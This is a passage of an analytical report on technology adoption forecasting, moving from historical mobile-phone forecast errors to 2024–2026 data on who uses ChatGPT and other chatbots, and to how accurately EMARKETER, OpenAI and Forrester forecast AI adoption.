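Some of these plans may also have been low partly because the companies could not afford to serve more customers. Joseph said that Vodafone's initial investment was $20 million, that a single switch cost $5 million and that a base station cost $200,000. At those prices, the investment would have bought one switch and 75 base stations, with nothing left over. The overseas shareholders doubted that a mobile network could succeed in a poor country, so Safaricom struggled to borrow more.

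### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also expected far more than arrived, and the best-documented example comes from the same industry. Mehta and Musey examined forecasts of the data that mobile phones would send and receive, including an influential series from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. They compared seven of its forecasts for North America with the actual traffic. Of the 29 yearly figures they could check, 19 were too high and 10 were too low. The figures that were too high missed by an average of 103 petabytes a month, and those that were too low by 81. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

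These forecasts were about how heavily people would use mobile data, and the number of users was not the main problem. The forecasts may have missed partly because people connected their phones to Wi-Fi at home and at work, so that data never reached the mobile network. The users were the expected ones, doing much what the forecasters expected over a cheaper connection. A forecast can therefore overstate the demand on one company's equipment even if it is right about what people want to do.

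The economist George Ford has objected that traffic is not the same as demand. Operators raise prices or limit use when a network is congested, so traffic will always be lower than what customers would have liked to send. Mehta and Musey replied that the forecasts already accounted for prices and supply limits, so comparing them with traffic is fair. Their reply seems reasonable for forecasts given in petabytes a month, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from operators holding use down.

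High forecasts suited companies that wanted more radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks use. The head of the FCC cited Cisco's projections to argue for 500 more megahertz of spectrum, and mobile operators cited them to warn of a crisis. Mehta and Musey did not accuse anyone of deliberate misrepresentation, but they pointed out that billions of dollars were at stake. Safaricom's sceptical shareholders had the opposite incentive, since a low forecast justified risking less money.

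According to Covell, AT&T's mobile business built too little for one wave of demand and then scaled back its plans for the next. It introduced a flat nationwide price in 1998. Subscribers rose by more than 50 percent, but the company increased its cell towers by only 6 percent, and the network clogged. In 2000, 35 percent of its customers left. The company spent $5 billion on equipment in 2001 and planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2002, while growth in subscribers across the industry halved as penetration neared 50 percent. At the end of 2002 it cut the planned launch of its next network from 13 cities to 4. Covell does not give the forecasts behind these decisions, so the episode does not show whether the forecasts were wrong. Companies made a much costlier mistake when they overbuilt fibre-optic networks around 2000.

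### Why famous misses are a biased sample

Most stories about bad forecasts are about products that succeeded. People rarely retell forecasts that were far too high for products that failed. Kelly mentions Telepoint, a cordless phone service that did well in Hong Kong and Singapore but failed in Britain. Few people remember it, let alone what its backers expected. Sheth and Sisodia, who knew the industry well, called the mobile phone "a rare instance" of a new technology whose prospects people had wildly underestimated.

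The size of the error also affects which stories people keep telling. Actual sales can exceed a forecast by 12,000 percent, as they did for American mobile phones, but they can't fall short of it by more than 100 percent. A forecast that was too low by a factor of 120 makes a better story than a product that sold a tenth of what was expected, even if the second error ruined the company.

These stories often come from people who benefited from the outcome. Joseph reported Safaricom's low forecast in interviews about its success, and MTN's executives announced that the Nigerian business had beaten its plan. Their accounts may be accurate, but a cautious plan makes the result look better, and, as with the DirecTV forecast, we would be less likely to have heard about a product that fell short.

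Suppose companies launch 100 products and forecast one million users for each. Sixty reach only 200,000 users, thirty reach about one million, and ten reach ten million. The forecasts were too high for sixty products and too low for only ten. But histories of technology will mostly cover those ten, so a reader would conclude that forecasters always guess too low.

But the products in this example have 142 million users in total, compared with a forecast of 100 million. Most of the forecasts were too high, but the total was too low because the ten successes outweighed the sixty failures. A company with a single product should worry more about the sixty, while an investor with a stake in all hundred would have underestimated the overall return. The share of forecasts that were too high therefore doesn't determine the average size of the error, and the famous stories are a poor guide to both.

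A fair test has to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out. Mehta and Musey came close by checking a whole series of forecasts, and about two-thirds of the figures were too high. Kelly's review of mobile phone forecasts suggested that the forecasts were too low, but it gave no count. Because both studies covered a product that had already succeeded, neither can show how often forecasters expect a mass market for something that people turn out not to want.

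## Who uses AI products in 2026, compared with the first users?

There is much better evidence about who adopted ChatGPT later than there is for mobile phones, where the evidence is thin and much of it comes from companies describing their own success. OpenAI publishes monthly data on who sends messages and what they are about, and independent surveys also reach people who don't use ChatGPT. Nearly all the sources show a broader group of users than the young, mostly male programmers who answered Gerling and colleagues' survey in April 2023, but they disagree about how far the gaps between groups have closed.

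### ChatGPT's messages since 2024

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. Each month OpenAI samples one million messages from adults, and a language model sorts them by topic and by whether they relate to work. Rijo (2026) reviewed all 24 files of the October release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

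| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Coding, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
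| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

ChatGPT was more than a year and a half old in July 2024, so the first column does not describe its first users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* has slightly earlier data. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, 37 percent had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52 percent did by July 2025. These are shares of users, while the table gives shares of messages, but together they suggest that women's share reached about half by mid-2025 and has stayed there.

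The fall in the share of work-related messages also seems to have stopped. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, put the share at 27 percent in June 2025, and it was slightly higher in September 2026. A forecaster who extended the trend from July 2024 to June 2025 in a straight line would have expected work messages to disappear by the summer of 2026.

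The shift towards older users has gone on for longer. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country over the past year, with gains of more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. The web analytics company Similarweb also estimates that the share of generative AI users aged 18 to 34 fell from 61 to 50 percent in two years, according to EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*. People aged 65 and over still send only about one in 37 ChatGPT messages, though they make up about one in seven of the world's adults.

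### What message shares leave out

A group's share of messages can rise without any new members. If 60 men and 40 women each send ten messages a day, the women send 40 percent of the total. If the women start sending 15 a day, they send half. We can't tell from OpenAI's data whether this happened or more women signed up.

Coding, maths and data analysis now have about a third of their old share of messages, but unless the total has fallen since June 2025, the number of these messages has roughly doubled. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages grew 3.4-fold between June 2024 and June 2025 and other messages grew eightfold, so the total grew more than fivefold.

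OpenAI's percentages are also less exact than they look. Users report their own ages. OpenAI guesses gender from first names, and the method it published with an earlier release accepts a name only if more than 95 percent of people with that name are of one gender. It also adds small random errors to the figures to protect privacy. A language model classifies a message as work if it seems likely to be part of someone's job, so a student's essay presumably counts as non-work.

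The sample's exclusions affect the work figures most. It leaves out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), people who have deleted their accounts, and people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. If a company buys business accounts for its staff, their messages are no longer counted, so the work share falls even if they use ChatGPT for work as much as before. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away.

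Codex probably explains little of the drop in technical messages, however. Chatterji and colleagues found that these messages had already fallen to about 5 percent of the total by July 2025, and OpenAI had launched Codex only that spring. Programmers may have moved to other companies' coding tools before then. If they did, ChatGPT data would show a decline in technical use even though the heaviest technical users were doing more with AI. A forecaster who treated ChatGPT as representative of all AI products would then underestimate these users' AI use.

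### Did the uses change because the users did?

Sign-up data suggest that the shift toward everyday uses in the table came only partly from ordinary people joining after programmers. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by sign-up date and found that later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones. The differences were small, though, and most messages in every cohort were unrelated to work. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts, as people who had joined early used ChatGPT for more personal things.

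This is encouraging for forecasters because early users' records can reveal a new use before later adopters arrive. But a cohort's usage can also change because some members leave. If an early cohort's programmers move to Codex and its office workers move to business accounts, the remaining usage will look more personal even if nobody who stayed has changed their habits.

The product also changed. OpenAI released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, and reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8 percent that quarter. The share was above 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. It had been 2 percent in 2024, and forecasters working from that year's records would have had to foresee the new generator to predict the rise, whichever users they studied.

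What people use chatbots for varies with age. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the share of American adults in each age group who use chatbots for various purposes. Dividing those shares by the share who use chatbots at all gives the percentages among users. About half of users under 30 create or edit images, compared with about a fifth of users aged 65 and over. Roughly 30 percent of the younger group and 9 percent of the older group use chatbots for emotional support. Nearly equal shares search for information (82 percent of the younger group and 87 percent of the older). The older group is somewhat more likely to ask for medical advice (48 against 41 percent) and to get news (35 against 23 percent).

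Older users use chatbots for fewer things than younger users do, mostly to ask questions with factual answers. That would make them cheaper to serve than people who generate images, but a company testing its product on 25-year-olds will hear too little about medical questions.

### Where the newer users live

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

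OpenAI shows this growth relative to each region's starting point, and the poorer regions started very low. Its country rankings have a similar limitation. OpenAI lists Haiti among the fastest risers in messages per person in the first quarter of 2026, but Haiti moved only from 91st place to 82nd.

Web traffic suggests a different picture of which countries are catching up. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates how many people visit the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and divides by population. Across the members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, the average rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. Use more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye, but the largest increase in percentage points was in Singapore, which already had the highest rate and rose from 36 to 63 percent.

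A country that goes from 2 to 6 percent has tripled its use but gained four percentage points, while Singapore gained 27 points without doubling its use. A forecaster who needs to know how many people will use a product should look mainly at the gain in percentage points. The Singapore figure is uncertain because, according to the OECD analysis, traffic estimates may be poor for small countries. The figure also leaves out AI built into other software.

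The gender split also varies widely by country. According to OpenAI, users with feminine names send well over half of the messages in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while men send most of them in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. If growth remains fastest in Africa and Asia, women's worldwide share could fall even as more women join in every country. These shares don't measure revenue, because a message from a free account counts the same as one from a subscriber.

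### Age and gender in independent surveys

Surveys count people rather than messages, and they include people who don't use AI. Pew Research Center compared the results of its 2024 and 2026 surveys by age.

| Age | Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
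| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

Since 2024, use has risen by 11 percentage points among both the youngest and the oldest Americans, so the gap between them is still 43 points. Use nearly doubled among the oldest and rose by a fifth among the youngest. People in their thirties and forties have caught up with the young, and slightly more of them now use chatbots every day.

When each age group is weighted by its rough share of the population, people aged 50 and over account for about a quarter of American chatbot users in 2024 and about 43 percent of the net increase since then. They are a little under half of all adults, so the newest American users are much closer in age to the population than the users of 2024 were. The change in Pew's question wording makes this estimate less certain, particularly if older people were more likely to try a chatbot once and stop.

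In the United States, the gender gap in AI use has nearly closed, but men are still more likely than women to use chatbots daily. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that use rose from 39 to 50 percent among men and from 28 to 47 percent among women. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women use a chatbot daily.

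This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that women send slightly more than half of ChatGPT's messages. The most likely explanation is that men use more products. In the United States, 44 percent of both men and women use ChatGPT, but men are more likely to use Gemini (29 versus 20 percent), Copilot (22 versus 13), Grok (11 versus 4) and Claude (9 versus 4). OpenAI's data cover only ChatGPT, the one leading chatbot whose American gender gap has disappeared. Part of the difference may also arise because OpenAI's data are worldwide.

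Surveys from other countries, all from 2025, show wide gaps by age and smaller ones by gender. OECD (2026) found that individuals' use differed most by age, with a gap of 53.6 percentage points, followed by education and income at about 21 points each. The gender gap was 4.2 points. Three-quarters of students used generative AI, compared with 12.5 percent of retired and other economically inactive people.

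Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work. Among workers with the same kind of job, education and income, those in their twenties were 31.6 percentage points more likely to use it than those in their fifties, and men were 6.7 points more likely than women, so differences in jobs don't fully explain the gaps.

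*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 adults in Italy, conducted between May and August 2025. In the past year, 87 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women had used a chatbot. These figures are far too high for the whole country, because respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the news, and 69 percent were graduates. The survey may also understate the age gap in use, since an online survey about AI is unlikely to reach many older people who avoid computers.

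| Source | Group and date | By age | By gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages worldwide, September 2026 | 30.6% from ages 18–24, 2.7% from 65 and over | 51.8% from feminine names |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 66% of under-30s use chatbots, 23% of over-65s | 50% of men, 47% of women |
| OECD | Individuals in OECD countries, 2025 | Gap of 53.6 points | Gap of 4.2 points |
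| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, mid-2025 | Twenties 31.6 points above fifties, for similar workers | Men 6.7 points above women, for similar workers |
| Savoldi and colleagues | Self-selected Italian speakers, mid-2025 | 92% of ages 18–34, 61% of 65 and over | 87% of men, 75% of women |

### Is the gap closing or widening?

OpenAI says ChatGPT is reaching beyond its early adopters, but Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) found the opposite trend in the United States. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, they used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. Younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster than older and poorer ones, and the gap was growing.

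Their data stop at the end of 2024 and leave out mobile phones, so they miss the period in which Pew found large gains among people over 50. If poorer households rely more on phones, the data also miss some of their use. But the two accounts can both be true of the same people at the same time, as in the earlier example of Segments A and B. In year two, 15 percent of A and 2 percent of B have adopted, a gap of 14 points. By year six the figures are 70 and 16 percent, and the gap is 54 points. Over the same four years, B's share of all adopters rises from 15 to 28 percent. A company would see its users becoming more varied, while a population survey would find a widening gap between the two groups. The gap narrows only once adoption in A has nearly reached its limit.

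American chatbot use in 2026 seems to be somewhere in the middle of that process. Use has reached 66 percent in the youngest group, where growth is slowing. It is rising fastest in the middle groups and is still low in the oldest. This pattern doesn't show that the oldest group will follow, because it would look much the same at this stage if use among people over 65 were going to level off at 30 percent.

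Blank and colleagues also found that earlier browsing habits partly explain who adopts early. They scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on websites that offered what a chatbot can do. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The difference is modest, but a forecaster could have had this kind of data before launch.

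Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, and 21 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of that 21 percent started and nobody stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49 to about 60 percent, a smaller gain than in the year and a half before the survey. Some of the others may change their minds, though, since Ma and colleagues' work suggests that non-users can underestimate chatbots.

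### Do newer users use it more over time?

Later adopters would matter more to a forecast of total use if they started slowly and then caught up. OpenAI reports that recent adopters sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, although this cumulative count can only go up.

The figures come from a sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only accounts opened by the end of November were six months old by then, so the 50 percent figure is based on about six and a half weeks of sign-ups. Their sixth month also fell just after the new image generator came out. Some of the increase may therefore come from a better product, which would have raised everybody's use, and some from people learning what ChatGPT is good for.

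OpenAI excluded anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account. Suppose 100 people sign up, 30 never send a message, and the other 70 each send ten a day at first and 15 a day after six months. Average use rises by 50 percent whether it is calculated for the 70 (from 10 to 15) or for all 100 (from 7 to 10.5). Leaving out the silent accounts therefore raises the average per account but does not change the growth rate. A forecaster who multiplied 100 sign-ups by 15 messages would predict 1,500 messages a day instead of the correct 1,050.

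How the calculation treats people who quit matters much more. OpenAI does not list them among its exclusions. If they count as sending zero messages, the 50 percent increase is impressive, because those who stayed must have increased their use by even more to make up for those who left. But if the calculation covers only people who are still active, the group's total use may not have grown at all. If a third of the original users left and the rest send 50 percent more messages, the total is the same as at the start.

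The result also depends on how OpenAI averaged its users. If one person goes from one message a month to three and another goes from 100 to 50, their individual growth rates average plus 75 percent, even though their combined total falls from 101 messages to 53. Many new users start with only a few messages, so the choice of average could make a large difference. OpenAI's description is unclear about which average it used, so it is safer to treat the figure as evidence that many new users do more over time than to use it as a multiplier for total demand.

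The 2025 paper covers a longer period, because it followed cohorts from ChatGPT's first months. OpenAI says cohorts became more active over time because models improved and people found new uses. But that growth may have a limit. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news article about the paper, messages per user in the established cohorts had been flat since June 2025, and growth was coming from newer sign-ups. The paper's data end in July 2025, so the plateau had lasted only a month or two, at a time of year when students send fewer messages.

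If users do level off after about their first year, average use per person will grow quickly while a service is gaining many new users and slow down when sign-ups slow, even if new users behave just as earlier ones did. In that case, it would be a serious mistake to assume that the 50 percent rise will repeat every six months, which would mean that a person who joined in late 2025 would be sending five times as many messages by late 2027.

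## How accurate have forecasts of AI adoption been so far?

ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so no long-range forecast of AI adoption has reached its target date. Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check, but only against a later figure that measures the same thing. For example, a forecast that 61 percent of Americans would use generative AI in 2026 would match Harvard University's tracker but fall well short of CCIA's 75 percent, which includes anyone who has ever tried it.

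Few published forecasts can be checked against a later figure for the same measure. The clearest exceptions are from EMARKETER, a market research company that sells forecasts to advertisers, and from OpenAI and Forrester.

| Forecaster | Made in | Measure | Forecast | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMARKETER | 2023 | Monthly US users of generative AI, 2024 | More than 100 million | 100.1 million |
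| EMARKETER | 2023 | Monthly US users of generative AI, 2025 | About 117 million | 121.1 million |
| EMARKETER | 2023 | Monthly US users of ChatGPT, 2024 | Just under 80 million | 67.7 million |
| OpenAI (internal target) | Not public | Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, end of 2025 | 1 billion | 900 million in February 2026 |
| Forrester | January 2026 | When ChatGPT passes 1 billion weekly users | In the coming months | September 2026 |

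### EMARKETER's first forecast

EMARKETER counts as a generative AI user anyone in the US, of any age, who enters a prompt into a generative AI system at least once a month. Its first forecast, *ChatGPT Usage to Grow Nearly 900% in 2023* (July 2023), projected 77.8 million users in 2023, more than 100 million in 2024 and over a third of the population by 2025. The Citizen's *Older Millennials, Gen X drive surge in Generative AI usage* reports that EMARKETER expected 87.9 million ChatGPT users in 2025, or 75.2 percent of all generative AI users, which implies a total of about 117 million.

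EMARKETER's forecast of 77.8 million generative AI users was for calendar year 2023, which its report *How generative AI is transforming the workplace* (2023) counts as ChatGPT's second year. EMARKETER's *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets* describes the figure as the number of users in the two years after ChatGPT's release, which is easy to misread as late 2024. Comparing the forecast with late 2024 usage would wrongly suggest a miss of more than 20 million. Half of 2023 was already over when EMARKETER published the number, so it was partly an estimate of current use.

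EMARKETER's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were close to its later estimates. *Generative AI hits 100 million user milestone in US* (2024) put the number of US users at 100.1 million for 2024, and the company's figure for 2025 was 121.1 million, less than 4 percent above what it had expected two years earlier. But EMARKETER produces these later estimates itself, from surveys and web traffic, so the match doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

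Other surveys support the 2024 figure. Bick and colleagues found that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI, or roughly 94 million people. Pew found that 12 percent of those aged 65 and over had ever used a chatbot, which adds about 7 million. The two groups total about 101 million people, not counting teenagers, although some of these adults used AI less than once a month.

EMARKETER's forecast of work use is harder to judge. In 2023 it expected 26.6 percent of internet users, or about 82 million people, to use generative AI at work each month by 2025. Surveys found that about 41 percent of workers, or roughly 67 million people, used it at the end of 2025, so the forecast looks about a quarter too high. But EMARKETER's own figure for 2026 is 93.4 million work users, which suggests the forecast may not have been too high. That figure would be well over half of U.S. workers, more than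 any of the worker surveys found.

EMARKETER's forecasts for ChatGPT alone were less accurate. According to Ecomhunt's *How To Increase Your Online Store Sales With ChatGPT* (2024), EMARKETER's 2024 forecast put ChatGPT at 67.7 million monthly users, about 15 percent below what the company had expected a year earlier. It also put ChatGPT's share of generative AI users at 67.6 percent, already lower than the 75.2 percent the company had predicted for 2025. The forecast total for all products hardly changed, so by EMARKETER's own estimates, its error was in how users would divide among products.

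Some of the error may have been there from the start. The 2023 forecast gave ChatGPT 61.5 million monthly users that year, but Pew found that only 18 percent of adults, or about 47 million people, had ever used it. The 2024 cut may also have gone too far. In early 2026, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT and 49 percent used any chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT. That share is not directly comparable with EMARKETER's, because EMARKETER also counts people who use only image generators or writing tools.

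### The jump in spring 2026

In mid-2025, EMARKETER's *GenAI User Forecast 2025* (Bourne, 2025) projected that yearly user growth would slow from 9.8 percent in 2026 to 5.8 percent in 2029, when there would be about 163 million users. The matching forecast for 2026 was 133.0 million users, according to EMARKETER's *FAQ on generative AI*. In the spring of 2026, the company raised that figure by 15 percent, to 152.9 million. EMARKETER's *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* projects 164.9 million users in 2027, more than the earlier forecast had for 2029, and 189.3 million in 2030.

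Some of the extra 20 million probably comes from a change in who counts as a user. The note to EMARKETER's January 2026 forecast (2026) excluded generative AI embedded in search engines and did not mention AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. By June, EMARKETER's *Generative AI Users* (2026) listed AI Mode and an Amazon shopping assistant among the products that count, but still left out the automatic summaries above ordinary search results. The spring forecast seems to use the wider definition, since *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* (Elliott and Liu, 2026) gives almost the same total for 2030 and includes AI Mode users in it.

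The revision is consistent with a one-time widening of the definition. The 2025 forecast, extended at 5.8 percent a year, reaches about 172 million in 2030, 17 million below the new forecast. The gap in 2026 was 20 million. EMARKETER therefore raised the whole curve by a similar amount and changed its growth after 2026 very little. A one-time surge of new users would have the same effect.

Surveys suggest that the old forecast was too low even without the new definition. Harvard's 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 is about 126 million, and Pew's 23 percent of those aged 65 and over is about 14 million. The total is 140 million adults, while the old forecast was 133.0 million and included children. Some of the 140 million use AI less than once a month, but probably not many, since Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026)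 reports that nearly 90 percent of users say they use it every week. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the 20 million comes from forecasting error and how much from the new definition, because some respondents may have counted AI Mode as generative AI.

The spring forecast also predicts a sharp slowdown. The number of weekly users would grow by 33.4 percent in 2026 but by only 8.2 percent in 2027. Monthly users would grow by about 26 percent in 2026, if EMARKETER's figure for 2025 still stands, and by 7.8 percent in 2027. These rates imply that occasional users are becoming regular ones in 2026, but that this shift is nearly over by 2027. For example, if 70 of every 100 monthly users used AI weekly in 2025, the number would rise to about 74 in 2026 and stay there in 2027.

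A year earlier, EMARKETER predicted a similar slowdown for 2026, which did not happen. It now interprets the slowing growth of individual products as a sign that saturation is arriving faster than expected, even though it has just raised its forecast for every year to 2030. Growth must slow eventually, because a user base that already includes half the population can't keep growing 26 percent a year for long, but EMARKETER's record gives little reason to trust its prediction of when.

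### Right total, different people

EMARKETER's 2023 forecast, *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow*, reported that male users outnumbered female users roughly two to one and predicted that the gap would "narrow somewhat" by 2025. It linked the gap partly to employment, because most users at the time used AI for work. It also predicted that use would remain concentrated among the young, although it said older people might join.

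If "somewhat" meant that the ratio of men to women would fall from 2:1 to 3:2, the 2023 forecast implied about 70 million male users and 47 million female users in 2025. By early 2026, Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots. Dividing EMARKETER's later estimate of 121 million users in line with Pew's figures gives about 61 million men and 60 million women. On these assumptions, the forecast was 9 million too high for men and 13 million too low for women, but only 4 million too low overall.

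That is an illustration, and the real errors may have been smaller, because Pew asked its question a few weeks after 2025 ended and S&P Global (2025) still found that use leaned heavily towards men that year. But it shows that a forecast can get the total almost exactly right and still describe the users poorly. A company that had planned its advertising or features around the 2023 description would have been badly prepared.

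EMARKETER has since also changed its forecast of who will adopt generative AI. MediaPost's *Stock Platform Predicts GAI Growth, Use* (2025) reported that in mid-2025 EMARKETER expected adoption to grow fastest among Generation Alpha, then aged 12 and under. It forecast that Generation Alpha would overtake baby boomers by 2027 and that more than 40 percent of the generation's internet users would be using generative AI by 2029. Fifteen months later, MediaPost's *AI Generational Shift Gives Media Buyers New Demographics* (2026) reported that EMARKETER now expected women and older people to drive growth. EMARKETER had already raised its forecast of total users by 20 million in spring 2026, when it also expected most new users to come from Google's tools.

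The forecast for women was revised after their chatbot use had already grown. According to Pew's figures, women accounted for more than 60 percent of the increase in chatbot use between 2024 and early 2026. They are only three percentage points behind men, a gap of about 4 million people.

Adoption has much more room to grow among older people. S&P Global found that people aged 55 and over rose from 25 to 28 percent of American ChatGPT users in the eighteen months after early 2024, while the total number of users grew quickly. If people aged 65 and over came to use chatbots as much as those aged 50 to 64 do now, that would add about 12 million users, a third of the growth that EMARKETER expects between 2026 and 2030, but nobody has tested whether they will.

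### OpenAI's billion

OpenAI, meanwhile, expected too many users. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. OpenAI's own count for February 2026 was 900 million (Digital Applied, 2026). If the sources were right about the target, the company was at least 10% short in December, unless its user count fell over the winter.

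Reports mix weekly and monthly users, which makes it easy to misdate when ChatGPT reached a billion users. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported over a billion monthly users in June 2026. That means about 900 million weekly users if nine in ten monthly users are active each week, as Stanford's figures for Americans suggest. The weekly count passed a billion later, in September, according to EMARKETER's *Future of Digital keynote* (2026), more than eight months after the target date. The number of people who have ever used ChatGPT must be larger than either count, but nobody outside the company knows it.

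Growth had been fast enough to make the target look reasonable. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million later that year. In the year to February 2026, it gained about 500 million, or more than 40 million a month. At that pace it would have passed a billion in May, consistent with Forrester's January prediction that it would do so in the coming months. Instead, growth slowed to around 14 million a month, and ChatGPT took about seven months to add the last 100 million.

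The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* attributes the shortfall to competition, chiefly the growth of Google's chatbot, Gemini. Hale also reported that ChatGPT's market share had dropped below half, which fits this explanation. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that overall AI adoption was roughly on trend while people were spreading across more products, so a general loss of interest does not seem to have caused the shortfall.

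But ChatGPT can lose market share without losing users. About nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT, so most people who take up Gemini seem to keep using ChatGPT too. They drop out of its weekly count only if they go a whole week without using it. Competition may have slowed growth more by reaching new users first than by drawing away existing ones, especially outside the United States. A Bass model would also predict some slowdown without any competitors, and the evidence does not separate these causes. Unexpected groups of new users cannot explain this miss, because women and older people were joining in large numbers at the time, which would have raised the count.

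A target is also different from a forecast. Companies often set targets they expect to miss about half the time, to push their staff. No one has reported what OpenAI's forecasters privately thought most likely.

The Journal had also reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about paying for the company's future computing contracts. She and Sam Altman replied in a joint statement that, as The Decoder describes it, dismissed reports of disagreement between them but did not dispute the user figures.

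In forecasts for the next few years, which company leads can depend on who counts as a user. Elliott and Liu expect Google to have more American users than ChatGPT in 2027, counting each person who uses Gemini, AI Mode or both once. Under the January definition, which did not list AI Mode, Google's lead might come later or not at all. An investor would need to know whether Google is expected to lead because its chatbot is winning or because many people click a tab in a search engine they already use.

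### Forecasts with no clear outcome

Some forecasts are too loosely defined to score. Forrester predicted that in 2024, 60 percent of people sceptical of generative AI would use it, "knowingly or not". No survey can count people who use it without knowing, so including them made the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

Deloitte's *Gen AI inside software* made a similar distinction and gave figures for each category. It forecast that in 2026 about 29 percent of adults in developed countries would make at least one search a day that returned an AI summary, while only 10 percent would use a separate generative AI app daily. It expected older people in particular to encounter generative AI through search. The 10 percent figure looks low for the United States, where Pew found that 24 percent of adults used a chatbot daily in early 2026 and Stanford's figures imply about 15 percent. But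 Deloitte's forecast covered many countries, and Americans may use chatbots more than average. If EMARKETER decided to count search summaries, its total could jump again even if no one's habits changed.

Firms' expectations about their own AI use can be checked in 2029. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries which kinds of AI their firms used and which they expected to use in three years. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms expected to use more of every kind except generative AI. They expected to use less generative AI in most of the countries, with the largest declines in the United States, Britain and Germany. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some.

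This seems inconsistent with the surveys of individuals, since two of the three that Stanford follows show use still rising. Executives may be planning to drop unsuccessful trials. They may also expect generative AI to become part of ordinary software, so people don't think to report it. In that case, the firms' forecast could be accurate in 2029 even if their staff use more generative AI than ever. EMARKETER expects the number of Americans who use generative AI at work to rise by more than a third, from 93.4 million in 2026 to 127.2 million in 2030. For both forecasts to be right, most of the new users would have to work for firms that already use generative AI, or bring it to work themselves.

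## What do later users mean for revenue and for spending on compute?

AI companies forecast users largely to decide how much compute to buy and how to pay for it. They often sign contracts for compute years before they need it. Forecasting the number of users isn't enough, because people who join later may pay less than the first users, send fewer messages, or make requests that take more compute.

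### Two sums over groups

A forecaster can get from users to money and machines with two sums:

revenue = users × share paying × price, added up over all groups, plus advertising

compute = users × messages per user × compute per message, added up over all groups

The compute calculation covers only answering requests. Training new models takes additional compute, and the amount depends more on the company's plans than on its users.

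In a hypothetical example, group A, the early adopters, has 100 million users. Ten percent of them pay $20 a month, and the average user sends 20 messages a day. Group B joins later and has 200 million users. Two percent of them pay $8 a month, and the average user sends five messages a day.

| | Group A | Group B | Both | Change from A alone |
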